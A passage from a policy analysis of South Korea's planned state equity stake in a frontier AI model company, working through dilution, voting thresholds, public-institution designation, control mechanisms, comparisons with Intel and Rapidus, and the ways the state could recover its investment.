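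Copying Yozma would be expensive at this scale. If the Frontier company doubled in value, an option to buy the state's shares at cost would give private investors a gain of 4.7 trillion won, minus interest. Israel could accept giving up its gains because it mainly wanted to create a venture capital industry, which it did. The science ministry mainly wants an AI model, so it might accept a similar bargain, but it would then have to explain to taxpayers why the state had bought shares at all.

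## Working out how large a share the state would own

No official has announced what percentage of the Frontier company the state will own. *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung repeated the 4.7 trillion won figure in early November, and no percentage seems to have emerged from the December votes either. The ministry could hardly have set one yet, because the percentage depends on how much private investors put in and on the company's value before they invest.

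The state's own payment is the only fairly firm figure. The Assembly cut the Future Response Fund's project spending by 6.4 trillion won, but much of the cut came from moving 11 other programmes out of the fund (이데일리, *미래대응기금 사업비 6.4조원 줄어…혼인·출산지원금 등 11개 이관*, 2026).

### The formula

When everyone buys the same kind of share at the same price, the calculation is a single division:

State's share = state's payment ÷ value of the company after all payments

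The company's value after all the investors have paid is its pre-money valuation (what they agree it is worth just before they pay) plus everything they pay in. A new company has a pre-money valuation of zero, so at first it is worth the cash in its account.

Counting shares gives the same answer. Suppose an existing developer has 100 million shares and the investors agree it is worth 5 trillion won, or 50,000 won a share. The state's 4.7 trillion won then buys 94 million new shares, and private investors who pay the same sum get another 94 million. The company now has 288 million shares, of which the state owns 32.6%. The original owners have sold no shares, but their stake has fallen from 100% to 34.7%, which investors call dilution.

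Every row in the table below is an illustration, in trillions of won. None is a government plan.

| Illustration | Value before | State pays | Private investors pay | Value after | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company, equal cash | 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 50.0% |
| New company, 11 of private cash | 0 | 4.7 | 11 | 15.7 | 29.9% |
| The same with Park's rounded figures | 0 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 31.3% |
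| New company, equal cash, plus know-how valued at 2 | 2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 11.4 | 41.2% |
| Existing developer, equal cash | 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 14.4 | 32.6% |

In the know-how example, a developer contributes its existing model, code and patents to the new company, instead of cash, in return for shares. The developer would own 17.5% of the company, and the two cash investors would each own about 41%, which is 8.8 percentage points less than half.

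Staff ownership would probably reduce the state's share further, because AI researchers usually expect shares or options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). Korean law normally limits an unlisted company's options to 10% of its issued shares. If the equal-cash company granted the full 10% and staff used all their options, the state's share would fall from 50% to about 45.5%.

### What a later round would do

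A frontier developer rarely raises money only once. Suppose the equal-cash company needs new GPUs, and new investors value it at 20 trillion won and put in 10 trillion. The company is then worth 30 trillion, and the new investors own a third of it. Every earlier shareholder keeps two thirds of its old percentage, so the state's share falls from 50% to 33.3%.

In this example, the state's shares cost 4.7 trillion won and are now worth 10 trillion, but the state has lost influence. To stay at 50%, it would have had to buy half of the new shares for 5 trillion won, more than it paid for its original stake. The Commercial Act, Korea's main company law, normally requires companies to offer new shares to existing shareholders first, though a company's articles of incorporation can allow it to sell them to outsiders for business reasons such as acquiring technology. The state would therefore want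 the contract to protect its right to buy new shares, and would need the money to buy them.

A lower valuation would dilute the state much more. If the model disappointed and investors valued the same company at only 5 trillion won before putting in 10 trillion, the state's stake would shrink from 50% to 16.7%, worth 2.5 trillion won.

### When the company could become a public institution

The Act on the Management of Public Institutions makes 30% and 50% important. It lets the finance ministry designate a company as a public institution in two situations that matter here:

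- The government holds at least 50% of the shares.
- The government holds at least 30% and has effective control over the company's policy, for example through the power to appoint its executives.

The Act also counts shares that public institutions hold, alone or together with the government. The KDB is a public institution, so any shares it bought would be added to the state's. If the KDB supplied 1 trillion won of the 11 trillion in the second illustration, public holdings would rise from 29.9% to 36.3%. Shares bought with money from the National Growth Fund would probably count too, if the money came through the fund that the KDB manages.

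The ministry "may" designate a company that crosses a threshold, but it doesn't have to. The government did not designate Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, even though the KDB owned more than half of it for several years after rescuing it. But the bank meant to sell the shipbuilder. A company the state founded for a strategic purpose would have a weaker case for being left off the list.

Designation would affect the company's ability to hire. All public institutions must publish their pay, staffing and finances, and follow government guidelines on open recruitment. Those with at least 300 employees generally also face limits on total pay, need government agreement to add staff, and have their management evaluated every year. A new AI model company might be too small for these stricter rules at first, but smaller institutions often have to follow similar pay limits.

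In January 2024 the government took ETRI and the other state science institutes off the list, partly because the limits on pay and staff numbers made it hard to recruit good researchers. It would be odd to put a frontier AI company under the same limits three years later.

Under a separate law, the Board of Audit and Inspection, the state's auditor, must audit a company if the state has supplied at least half of its capital, and may audit it if the state has supplied less.

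If the state and private investors contribute equal amounts, the state's share is exactly at the 50% threshold. If private investors contributed slightly more, the company would avoid that test and the compulsory audit, but the state's share would still be far above 30%, so the ministry would have to decide whether the state had effective control. The more say the state negotiates for itself, the harder it would be to conclude that it lacks control.

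The government could also cross the line by changing its own payment. If the fund law's 20% limit on changes without a new vote applies to the Frontier money as a single item, and private investors still put in 4.7 trillion won, the state's share could range from 44.4% to 54.5%.

Rounding in Park's figures can move the state's share from 29.9% to 31.3%, which crosses the lower threshold of 30%. If the ministry wants to stay below 30%, as it did with the computing centre, a new company funded only in cash needs at least 10.97 trillion won from genuinely private sources.

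### When the state could block or pass a decision

Under the Commercial Act, an ordinary shareholder resolution needs the support of more than half of the votes present and at least a quarter of all shares. A special resolution needs at least two thirds of the votes present and at least a third of all shares. Shareholders need a special resolution for decisions such as changing the company's articles, merging it, selling its whole business or dissolving it.

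If every shareholder votes, which is likely in a company with only a few, the state's position is as follows:

| State's share of votes | Ordinary resolution | Special resolution |
|---|---|---|
| One third or less | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone |
| More than one third, less than half | Cannot block alone | Can block |
| Exactly half | Can block, cannot pass alone | Can block |
| More than half, less than two thirds | Can pass alone | Can block |
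| Two thirds or more | Can pass alone | Can pass alone |

An equal partnership could reach deadlock, since each partner could block the other. With 41.2%, the state could still block a merger or a sale of the business, but not ordinary resolutions. With 32.6%, 31.3% or 29.9%, it could block neither without an ally or a special right in the contract.

The later round leaves the state with exactly one third of the shares, one share short of a veto, because the other shareholders' two thirds is enough to pass a special resolution. The state could gain a veto for almost nothing by buying a few of the new shares during the round.

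The existing-developer example is nearly as close to the veto threshold. At a pre-money valuation of 4.7 trillion won, the state, the private investors and the original owners would each own one third. The state would have a veto over special resolutions at any lower valuation, but not at 5 trillion won. A disagreement of about 6% over the developer's value would decide whether the state gets a veto, and nobody can value an AI company that accurately.

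### How the valuation can go wrong

In the next table, also an illustration, the developer is really worth 5 trillion won, and only the value that the parties agree on changes from row to row. The state pays 4.7 trillion and private investors together pay the same, so in every row the company is really worth 14.4 trillion after the investment. Amounts are in trillions of won.

| Agreed value before | State's share | Original owners' share | Real value of the state's shares | Real value of the owners' shares |
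|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2% | 9.6% | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32.6% | 34.7% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 24.2% | 51.5% | 3.5 | 7.4 |

If the agreed value is too high, the public overpays. In the last row, the state and the private investors each lose 1.2 trillion won on the day of the deal, and the original owners gain 2.4 trillion. The state has some protection because private investors facing the same loss tend to push for a lower valuation. But that protection disappears if the private money comes from the original owners or from a supplier who expects to earn it back through contracts.

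A price that is too low drives founders away. In the first row, they give up nearly three quarters of what their company was worth and keep less than a tenth of the resulting company. No sensible founder would accept those terms unless the alternative was to compete against a rival with 10,000 free GPUs. A founder who did accept would have much less reason to stay, so the ministry might buy its stake cheaply and then lose the people it was paying for.

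The usual methods of valuing a company do not help much here. One is to estimate future profits and discount them to the present, but this company's profits depend on a model that does not exist. Another, looking at what investors recently paid for similar companies, works better for a startup than for a phone company such as SK Telecom.

An SPC that takes only cash avoids the valuation problem at first, because investors can agree on what cash is worth. This may be the best financial argument for the SPC. The problem returns if a developer asks for shares in exchange for its know-how. If the cash investors accept a value of 2 trillion won for know-how really worth 0.5 trillion, the state's 41.2% of the company is worth about 4.1 trillion, a loss of 0.6 trillion.

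Upstage's valuation provides a rough check on the 5 trillion won assumption. The company raised about 62 billion won in August 2025, reportedly at a valuation of about 0.8 trillion won. It is probably worth more now, 16 months later, but it would have to be worth more than six times that valuation to fit the existing-developer example. At 0.8 trillion won, an equal match would give the state 46.1% and leave Upstage's existing shareholders with 7.8%.

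The 2025 price may also be a poor guide to a deal this large. Investors who add 62 billion won are mostly buying a share of the existing company, but an investment of 9.4 trillion won is mostly a bet on what its team might do with the money. Upstage's owners would reasonably argue that the team is worth far more with 10,000 GPUs than without them, though the state could reply that it is providing the GPUs.

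The KDB, which is to review the Frontier investment, also invested in that Upstage round. If Upstage applied, the bank would be judging the price of a company in which it may still own shares, so it could benefit from a high price. Another institution should probably set the valuation in that case.

A pre-money valuation of 20 trillion won for the later round also looks high. Mistral, France's leading model developer, was valued at 11.7 billion euros (about 19 trillion won) in September 2025. AI company valuations have changed a lot since then, but the Frontier company would still need real customers to justify that figure.

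### If the state keeps the GPUs

These examples all assume that the company receives the full 4.7 trillion won. The ministry could instead buy the GPUs itself and lend them, as it does in the Foundation model project. In 서's record of the October hearing, Bae used the word "support" for the GPUs of both projects, which does not show who would own the new ones. Lending them might require the government to reclassify most of the equity budget.

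Without the 3.85 trillion won for GPUs, about 0.85 trillion would be left to buy shares. If private investors still paid 4.7 trillion in cash, the company would be worth 5.55 trillion and the state would own 15.3%. That is well below every threshold discussed above, and the company would be free to hire as it liked.

Private investors might then ask to match only the 0.85 trillion won. The state would again own 50%, but the company would have only 1.7 trillion won, and private investors would have contributed less than a fifth of what an equal match was supposed to raise. The state therefore needs to specify in the call for applicants whether lent GPUs count as part of its contribution.

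The rent on the GPUs matters just as much. If they lose their value evenly over five years, lending them costs the state about 0.77 trillion won a year before interest, and a rent at that level would cover it. Lending them for free would amount to a grant, and private shareholders, with 84.7% of the company, would get most of the benefit.

The ministry could also exchange the GPUs for shares. If the GPUs' value had fallen from 3.85 trillion won to 3 trillion by the handover, an equal match in cash would leave the state with 45% of the company instead of 50%. If Nvidia's prices kept rising, the state could end up with more than half, and the company could then qualify as a public institution.

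## Setting the state's say over the company and the model

A shareholder's percentage mainly determines its share of the profits. Its control also depends on the votes its shares carry, the company's contractual promises, and laws that apply to any owner. The state could therefore own half of the Frontier company and have little influence over its model, or own a tenth and be able to block the company's sale.

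Anthropic is an extreme example. Before its stock market listing, 진 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽, IPO 앞두고 창업진에 '50.1% 과반 의결권' 몰아준다…이유는?* that the company's seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes while each owning only about 2% of the shares.

### What the science ministry has said it wants

The ministry justifies the model as an asset for national security and strategy, as 안 recorded, but it has not explained what control the state should have over it. That justification could support quite different terms. If the model is a security asset like a weapon, the state would want to keep the weights secret, give the armed forces access and stop foreigners from buying the company. If the aim is only to keep Korean companies from depending on foreign suppliers, publishing the weights might serve it better. The ministry cannot fully meet both aims, because it cannot recall the weights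 once other people have downloaded them.

No governance terms were public when Bae testified on 23 October, and none seem to have appeared by 5 December. According to 이, Park Jeong-ha asked the ministry at that hearing to disclose the design from the beginning.

### Votes and board seats

Shareholders choose the directors, but the directors or the managers they appoint decide when to release a model, what to charge and whom to hire. Board seats therefore give the state more say over the model than shareholder votes do.

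Under the Commercial Act, shareholders elect directors by ordinary resolution, so a united majority can fill every seat, and a state with 29.9% of the votes might get none. Cumulative voting would help by letting shareholders give all their votes to a few candidates. If shareholders elected seven directors at once, the state would need just over an eighth of the votes to be sure of each seat. It could be sure of two seats with 29.9%, and three with 41.2% or 50%. However, an unlisted company can exclude cumulative voting in its articles, and the private investors may want to. A shareholder agreement that reserves seats for the state would be simpler.

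A director nominated by the state owes duties to the company and, since an amendment in July 2025, to its shareholders as a whole, so the director is not the state's agent. Suppose the ministry asks its director to support letting the army use the model for free, which would cost the company 100 billion won a year. The director might be personally liable for agreeing if the company got nothing in return. A board seat gives the state information and a chance to persuade the other directors, but it is a poor way to give the company instructions.

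### Could the state have a golden share?

A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, however small the holder's stake. It would suit a ministry that wants to prevent a foreign takeover without running the company, but Korean company law does not seem to allow golden shares in ordinary companies.

Article 344 of the Commercial Act lists the ways in which classes of shares may differ: their rights to dividends and to assets left after liquidation, their voting rights, and whether they can be bought back or converted into other shares. Most lawyers read this list as complete, and it does not include a veto. Early proposals for the 2011 reform of the Act included veto shares, but the final law left them out. The Assembly could authorise a veto share by special law. 송 describes two changes to the fund law, neither of which concerns classes of shares.

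The voting rules are also fairly strict:

- Article 369 gives each share one vote. A separate law allows founders of unlisted venture companies up to ten votes a share under certain conditions, but that privilege is for founders and not for the state.
- Article 344-3 allows shares with no vote, or with no vote on particular matters. Together they cannot exceed a quarter of all issued shares.

Under the second rule, the state could not make a large investment entirely passive. If it owned 50% of the company, it could take at most half of its shares without votes. It would then hold 25 of every 75 votes, exactly one third, which is just too few to block a special resolution. If it owned 29.9% and took the same 25% of the company in non-voting shares, it would have about 6.5% of the votes. A smaller share of the votes would also weaken any claim that the state has effective control, which is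 one of the tests for treating the company as a public institution.

The closest substitute for a golden share is a clause in the company's articles of association that raises the majority needed for important decisions. The KDB has used one at GM Korea, General Motors' Korean arm. The bank owned about 17% of the company, and the articles required 85% support for major decisions, so the bank could block them.

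In October 2018 GM approved a plan to split off its Korean research division without the bank's vote. The Seoul High Court suspended the decision the following month because it lacked the required 85% approval. The veto made GM negotiate with the bank, which examined GM's business plan and then supported the split, and it went ahead in December.

This kind of clause gives the same veto to every shareholder with a similar stake, so a telecoms company with 20% could block decisions as easily as the state. The state would also lose its veto if later funding rounds diluted it below the required percentage, whereas a true golden share would survive dilution.

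### Promises in a contract

The state can get most of what it might want from a golden share through a shareholder agreement, a contract among the investors and usually the company. The agreement can require the company to ask the state before it merges, issues new shares or moves important assets abroad. Korean companies must treat their shareholders equally, so it was unclear for some time whether one investor could have such a right. In July 2023 the Supreme Court overturned a ruling that a clause of this kind was void, holding that unequal treatment can be lawful when there is a good enough reason for it, such as the company's need for the investment.

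A contract often cannot undo a breach. If the company issues shares without asking the state, the state can claim a penalty or damages, but the new shares will usually remain valid. Money may be an adequate remedy for ordinary business decisions, but it would be nearly useless after a release of the model's weights. The state would therefore want advance notice of any release and enough time to ask a court to stop it.

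Contracts work better where the state wants to receive something from the company. The company could license the model to the armed forces and public bodies, and deliver a copy of each version to run on government computers. If financial trouble led the company to stop providing an online service, the armed forces could keep using the weights they already had. The same contract could set a discount for public bodies. It would have to specify which versions it covers, since the state might otherwise have rights only to a model that is outdated by 2029.

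To guard against a sale to foreigners, the investors could agree to offer their shares to one another first. They could also require the board's approval for any share transfer in the company's articles, which the Commercial Act permits. The second method is stronger because a buyer cannot make the company recognise a transfer the board has not approved. Board approval would not help much if a foreign buyer took over one of the private investors instead, so the contract would need to cover that too.

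### Laws that apply to any owner

South Korea's law on protecting industrial technology already restricts exports of "national core technology". A company that developed such a technology with state research funding needs the industry ministry's approval to export it or to sell control of the company to a foreign buyer. A company that developed it without such funding generally only has to report the plan, although the ministry can intervene if the export would seriously harm national security.

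By switching from a grant to equity, the science ministry may have weakened the state's control over exports, a risk that nobody seems to have discussed publicly. If the model were a core technology, a research grant would clearly bring it under the stricter rule. Buying shares may not count as funding research, even if the company spends all the money on research. The ministry could avoid the problem by having the company accept the approval rule in its contract.

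All this assumes that the model is on the list of core technologies. In 2025 the list mainly covered fields such as chips, displays, ships and batteries, and a general-purpose AI model did not fit it well. Adding the model would make an open release difficult, since anyone abroad could download the weights. It might also discourage foreign customers who wanted to run the model on their own computers.

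The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is less of an obstacle. It can require developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations to assess and manage safety risks. 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs might reach that level in about a month. The Act does not give the government a general right to choose who may use a model or when the company releases it.

No law lets the state keep researchers in their jobs. An employer generally needs a worker's consent to transfer them to another company, and courts enforce bans on joining competitors only within limits. The table compares what each method could do about the main decisions.

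| Decision | Votes and board seats | Contract | General law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | A majority of the board decides | Can require or forbid release, or require notice | Could restrict release if the model is a core technology |
| Defence and public access | Weak, because directors must serve the company | Licence, with copies for the state | Does little beyond ordinary public purchasing |
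| Prices | The board or managers decide | Discounts or price limits for public bodies | Competition law limits abuse by a dominant company |
| Sale to foreigners | More than a third of votes can block a merger or sale of the business | Consent rights and first refusal on shares | Approval or reporting for core technologies |
| Moving staff | The board can reorganise, but staff can refuse a transfer | Bonuses for staying, limits on lending staff to shareholders | Protects the worker's choice |
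| Stopping the project | Two thirds of votes can dissolve the company | The state can withhold later payments | Does not normally apply |

Contracts look like the most useful way for the state to influence nearly every decision about the model, while votes are more useful for decisions about the company, especially a merger or a change of directors. If the ministry mainly wants access to the model, it could take a smaller share of the votes in exchange for a good licence, which private investors might also find easier to accept.

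### Who would cast the state's votes

The government has not said who would exercise its rights as a shareholder. The plausible candidates are the ministry that manages the Future Response Fund, the science ministry and the KDB.

By default, the fund's manager would probably exercise the state's say. Under the State Property Act, the minister responsible for a public fund manages the fund's property, including shares. That minister is likely to be the Minister of Planning and Budget, Park Hong-geun, who presented the fund bill to the Assembly on 2 December (pictured in 임's article). His ministry knows public finance but has no particular knowledge of AI models.

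The National Finance Act also requires the manager to vote a fund's shares faithfully in the fund's interest and to disclose how it voted. If a foreign company offered to merge with the Frontier company at twice the current share price, the fund would gain by accepting, but the state might want to refuse on security grounds. The manager could argue that the fund exists partly to build up strategic technology, but it would be safer to settle in the fund's rules, before any takeover offer, whether that justifies a refusal.

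The planning ministry might delegate the votes on the state's shares to the science ministry, because it understands the project best. But the science ministry also chooses which company receives the investment, so it would be judging its own choice and might keep supporting a failing company longer than an outside investor would.

If the government invested through the KDB or a fund it runs, the bank would vote the shares. The KDB has long experience as a shareholder in troubled companies, and could be quicker to replace a bad manager. But the state owns the bank, so political pressure would remain. If the KDB also lent to the company, it would have a reason to prefer safe repayment over a risky attempt to train a better model.

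The best arrangement might be for the KDB to vote on financial matters and the science ministry to enforce the contract on access, security and release. A company could then at least tell whether a request came from its shareholder or from a customer. The ministry and the bank would still need to agree on who decides in an emergency, for instance if the company runs out of money and its only bidder is foreign.

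### Intel: a tenth of the company and almost no say

On 22 August 2025 the chipmaker Intel announced that the US government would invest $8.9 billion in the company's shares. The government had already promised nearly all of this money in another form. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips.

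The government agreed to take 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each. The market price that day was $24.80, so the shares were worth about $10.7 billion. Existing shareholders bore the cost of the discount through dilution.

Intel's announcement described the stake as passive. The government got no board seat and no special right to information. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions. It also received a five-year warrant, which is a right to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. The government can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. This makes a sale of the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders but does not forbid it.

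When the US government became a large shareholder in Intel, it lost some of its rights as a grant-giver. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants, and the deal removed the terms that would have let the government reclaim that money or share in certain profits. South Korea's science ministry should be wary of assuming that equity gives it more influence than a grant would.

The government also has more influence than the formal terms give it. Two weeks before the announcement, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met the president, kept his job and agreed to the deal. Intel then warned investors in a filing that having the US government as a major shareholder could harm its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales in 2024. A Korean model company hoping to sell to foreign governments could have a similar problem.

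The US government's stake in Intel has not kept other investors away. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion at $23.28 a share, and by January 2026 Intel's share price was more than twice what the government had paid. Demand for chips also rose, so this is weak evidence that state ownership attracts capital, but it suggests that investors can tolerate a state shareholder that mostly stays out of management.

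South Korea could not safely copy the voting promise if it held a much larger stake. Other shareholders can still remove bad directors when an owner of 10% always votes with the board, but not when an owner of 50% does. The state could instead promise to vote its shares in the same proportions as everyone else's, or stay free to vote as it chooses when directors are elected.

### Rapidus: fewer votes and a veto

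Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is trying to manufacture some of the world's most advanced chips in Hokkaido. It resembles the Frontier project more than Intel does because it started with little more than a plan and the state wanted private companies to share the cost. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, invested its first 7.3 billion yen.

The Japanese government first supported Rapidus through research contracts and subsidies, which came to about 1.7 trillion yen by the 2025 fiscal year. In 2025 it changed the law so that a public agency, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, could also buy shares. Rapidus announced in February 2026 that it had raised 267.6 billion yen, of which 100 billion (roughly $640 million) came from the agency and 167.6 billion from 32 private companies. The government planned to invest about 150 billion yen more during the 2026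 fiscal year.

The state provided 37% of the money in that round but reportedly received about 11.5% of the votes. Many of its shares carry no vote unless it converts them, which it can do if the company gets into serious trouble. The state also holds a golden share that lets it veto certain major decisions, mainly to prevent control of the company or its technology from passing to unfriendly parties.

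Japan's Companies Act makes it fairly easy to give the state a veto, because it expressly lets a company issue shares whose holder must approve specified decisions. Japan's industry minister has held such a share for years in INPEX, a listed oil and gas company. In Korea, the ministry would have to create the same veto through contracts and a higher voting threshold, and at most a quarter of the company's shares could be non-voting.

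The Rapidus terms are attractive in principle because managers run the company while it does well and the state can step in when it does not. Private investors would want the terms to define precisely when the state can convert its shares, since a state that could do so whenever it disliked a decision would effectively control the company. A missed payment is a clear trigger, but "insufficient performance" would be too vague for the Frontier company, at least until the ministry sets a clear target.

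It is too early to say whether the golden share works. Rapidus aims to begin mass production in 2027, and the government is not publicly known to have used its veto in a serious dispute. The 32 companies invested despite the golden share, but many are potential customers or suppliers, and some may have wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

### How much control is worth having

The best argument for state control is that private investors will not protect every public aim. If a foreign company offered a good price for the Frontier company in 2029, most investors would have good reason to accept. South Korea would then have paid for a model that another country could withdraw, which is the dependence Bae says he wants to avoid. Agreeing on a veto now would cost the state much less than buying out the other shareholders later.

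The risk is that officials would use their powers for other purposes. The US government acquired a golden share in US Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Within a few months, officials stopped US Steel from ending most work at an Illinois plant by threatening a veto. Saving jobs there may have been a legitimate aim, and the agreement was partly designed for it. But a Korean official with a similar power might be tempted to make the Frontier company put its GPUs in a politically important region, or release an unfinished model before an election.

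South Korea has its own example in KT, the former state telephone company. The government no longer owned shares in it directly, but the National Pension Service held roughly a tenth. In December 2022 the pension service publicly criticised how KT had decided to reappoint its chief executive, Ku Hyeon-mo, which started a long fight over who would run the company. Ku withdrew, the next nominee withdrew as well, and KT had no permanent chief executive until August 2023. The pension service said it wanted a fairer selection process, and there were reasonable complaints about the first one. Others saw political pressure, because the ruling party was attacking KT's candidates at the same time.

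The Frontier project will be at least as tempting. Bae told the audit that he had explained it at meetings the president attended, although he denied receiving an order, as 이 reported. Limiting the state's formal rights would not stop the presidential office from calling the company. Publishing those rights would at least help the company's managers refuse requests that exceed them.

State control could also deter the companies and engineers the project needs most. Companies stayed away from the computing centre when the state asked for 51% of it, though other terms were bad too. A veto over a foreign takeover probably matters little to engineers in their daily work. They are more likely to leave if a ministry can delay their papers, choose their research goals or hold down their pay. Their stock options would also be worth less if the state could block every profitable sale of the company.

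Several of these aims do not require shares. The Foundation model project attached conditions to its support without owning any of its teams, and the ministry could put similar conditions into the Frontier contract. A funder has the most influence while it still has money to pay out, and it gives up that advantage if it pays everything upfront. If the state spends 3.85 trillion won on GPUs at the start, it will have less than 0.9 trillion left to withhold if the company breaks a promise.

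## Getting the public's money back

The state gets money back from its shares only if the company pays dividends or somebody buys the shares. Nam reports that the government chose equity so that the returns "can ultimately be shared with the public". This is the closest the government has come to promising a return, and the wording is Nam's summary, not an official's. The government does not seem to have set an exit date, a target return or a preferred way of selling.

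Unless the final law sets a different rule, dividends and sale proceeds would most likely go back into the Future Response Fund, because revenue from a Korean public fund's assets normally stays in the fund. In August, Money Today listed investment returns among the fund's planned sources of income, though that probably meant gains on the reserve.

A future government could then spend the money on almost anything the fund can pay for. The Assembly has already drawn on the fund's reserve to cover a net increase of 4.1 trillion won in the 2027 budget. According to 임, the increases included spending on childcare fees, job support and veterans' allowances. Spending AI profits on such things would count as sharing them with the public, though few people would notice where the money came from.

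### Ways out

A Korean company can normally pay dividends only from accumulated profits. The Frontier company will probably lose money for several years, and it would have to earn back those losses before it could pay any. Even then, a growing developer would usually rather buy GPUs than pay its shareholders, so dividends look like the slowest way to get the public's money back.

The state could sell its shares to another investor, but a large minority stake in an unlisted company can be very hard to sell. In 2023 the government received 29.3% of NXC, the holding company of the games group Nexon, when the founder's family paid inheritance tax in shares. The stake was valued at 4.7 trillion won. The government put it up for auction twice that December and nobody bid, presumably because the family still controlled the company. NXC owned a profitable business, so a stake in a loss-making AI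 developer could be harder to sell, especially if a security clause excludes foreign buyers.

A stock market listing looks more promising. Since 2021 Korea's main exchange has accepted companies worth at least 1 trillion won even if they make no profit. The state could then sell its shares gradually, as it did with Woori Financial Group, a banking group it rescued after the Asian financial crisis. The state put in about 12.8 trillion won and had recovered about 13.6 trillion when it sold its last shares in 2024, a gain of about 6% over more than two decades. This was far less than the interest on the money.

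The private partners could also agree to buy the state's shares on a set date. Letting the state force them to buy would repeat the put option that companies objected to in the computing centre tender. If buying were optional, as in Israel's Yozma programme, the partners would buy only when the company was doing well, and the state would give up most of the gain. A promise by the company itself to buy back the shares would be weak, because Korean law lets it redeem shares only out of profits.

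The state could also take its return as free use of the model. If this saved public bodies 200 billion won a year on AI services, they would save 1.4 trillion won over seven years, about 30% of what the state paid. However, the company would otherwise have earned some of that money, and the state would bear part of the loss as a shareholder.

### What the company would have to be worth

The next table is an illustration that starts with the state paying 4.7 trillion won for half of a new company. In every row after the first, a later funding round has reduced the state's share to a third. Seven years is roughly the life of a Korean venture fund and would mean an exit in 2034.

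| What the state needs to recover | State's share | Company value needed (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| Its payment, with no later round | 50% | 9.4 |
| Its payment, after a later round | 33.3% | 14.1 |
| Its payment plus 3% a year for seven years | 33.3% | 17.3 |
| The same, if later investors are first in line | 33.3% | 21.6 |
| Its payment plus 10% a year for seven years | 33.3% | 27.5 |

At 3% a year, 4.7 trillion won grows to 5.78 trillion after seven years. The state would own a third of the company, so the company would have to be worth about 17.3 trillion won for the state's stake to be worth that much.

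The 3% is the interest the state could have saved by repaying bonds. It doesn't include any compensation for the risk that the company fails. Private investors would want a much higher return, and the last row shows what the state would need if it asked for 10%.

The fourth row matters because later investors in Korean startups often buy preferred shares, which can entitle them to their money before ordinary shareholders get anything. In the dilution example, new investors pay 10 trillion won for a third of the company. If they had this right and a buyer paid 14.1 trillion won for the whole company, they would take 10 trillion first. The state would get half of the remaining 4.1 trillion, about 2 trillion, instead of the 4.7 trillion its shares appeared to be worth. The state could ask for a veto over such terms before it invests, when it has the most bargaining power.

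### What the GPUs would be worth

Most of the budget is for GPUs, which will lose most of their value well before 2034. Writing them off evenly over five years would add 0.77 trillion won a year to the company's expenses, on top of electricity and salaries. After two years, the GPUs would be worth 2.31 trillion won in its accounts.

Five years is a reasonable assumption for a server's useful life. Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. Some investors think servers last closer to three years, because each new generation of chips does the same work more cheaply.

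Large owners rarely sell thousands of used GPUs in public, so rents are a better guide to their value than resale prices. In 2023 some customers paid as much as $8 an hour for an H100. By October 2025 a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour, but by March 2026 the price had risen to roughly $2.35 because demand for AI was growing faster than the supply of chips. An old GPU can therefore hold its value for a while in a shortage. Counting on this would be risky, because a failed Frontier company might be renting out its GPUs in a year when other developers were failing too.

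The rent the science ministry currently pays for GPUs gives a rough idea of what such a company could recover. In the third stage of the Foundation model project, the ministry is paying about 40 million won to rent each chip for five months. At that price, 10,000 GPUs would bring in about 0.96 trillion won in their first year. If the rent then fell by 30% a year, they would bring in about 2.7 trillion won over five years, or roughly 70% of their purchase price, before running costs. Vera Rubin GPUs are faster than the chips the ministry rents today and might earn more at first.

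If the model failed, the state might therefore lose much of its investment, but probably not all of it. This assumes that the company stops training early. If it kept trying for three years before giving up, it would have missed the years of highest rent.

### Earning money from a model when others are free

For the company to be worth 17.3 trillion won in 2034, nearly all of its value would have to come from its business. If investors valued it at ten times its annual sales, those sales would have to be about 1.7 trillion won.

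The ministry wants to come close to models like those of Zhipu, a Chinese developer that publishes many of its best models. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan, about twelve times its revenue of 191 million yuan (less than 40 billion won). OpenAI, which kept its models closed, also lost money in those six months, with an operating loss of about $7.8 billion on revenue of about $4.3 billion. AI companies' sales have grown a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to 2034, but they suggest that the Frontier company could have many customers and still lose money.

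Investors were willing to overlook Zhipu's losses when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The offer price valued it at about HK$51 billion (roughly 9.5 trillion won), almost exactly what the Frontier company would need to be worth for the state to break even, assuming no later funding round and ignoring interest. A listing could therefore let the state profit long before the company does. But the state would have to sell while investors were still enthusiastic, and a government that calls the model a strategic asset might find it awkward to sell early.

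Zhipu also shows that a company can earn something from an open model. About 85% of its revenue in that half-year came from installing models on customers' own computers and charging for setup, adaptation and support. Korean banks and hospitals might pay for the same service. But other companies can offer it too once they have the weights, so the developer pays for training and has to share the income.

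The state's interests as a shareholder and as a government could then conflict. Suppose open release reduces the company's annual profit by 200 billion won but saves Korean users 500 billion won a year. If investors value the company at 15 times its profit, its value falls by 3 trillion won and the state's one-third stake loses 1 trillion. The users' savings would exceed the state's loss after two years, so release would be the better choice for the country. But whoever votes the fund's shares would have to explain why the state had reduced the value of its own investment.

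The 500 billion won in this example is probably too high. Korean users can already download Chinese models for free, so the savings should include only the value of the Korean model's advantages over them, such as better Korean-language ability or lower security risks. If the Korean model were only as good as the Chinese ones, most companies would save nothing by switching to it.

The company might reduce the conflict by selling each new model for six or twelve months before publishing the weights. Customers who need the latest model would pay, while universities and small companies would get an older one that was still useful. This would work only if the company kept improving its models, so it would still have to find the money for new GPUs around 2030.

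### If the public benefit is the return

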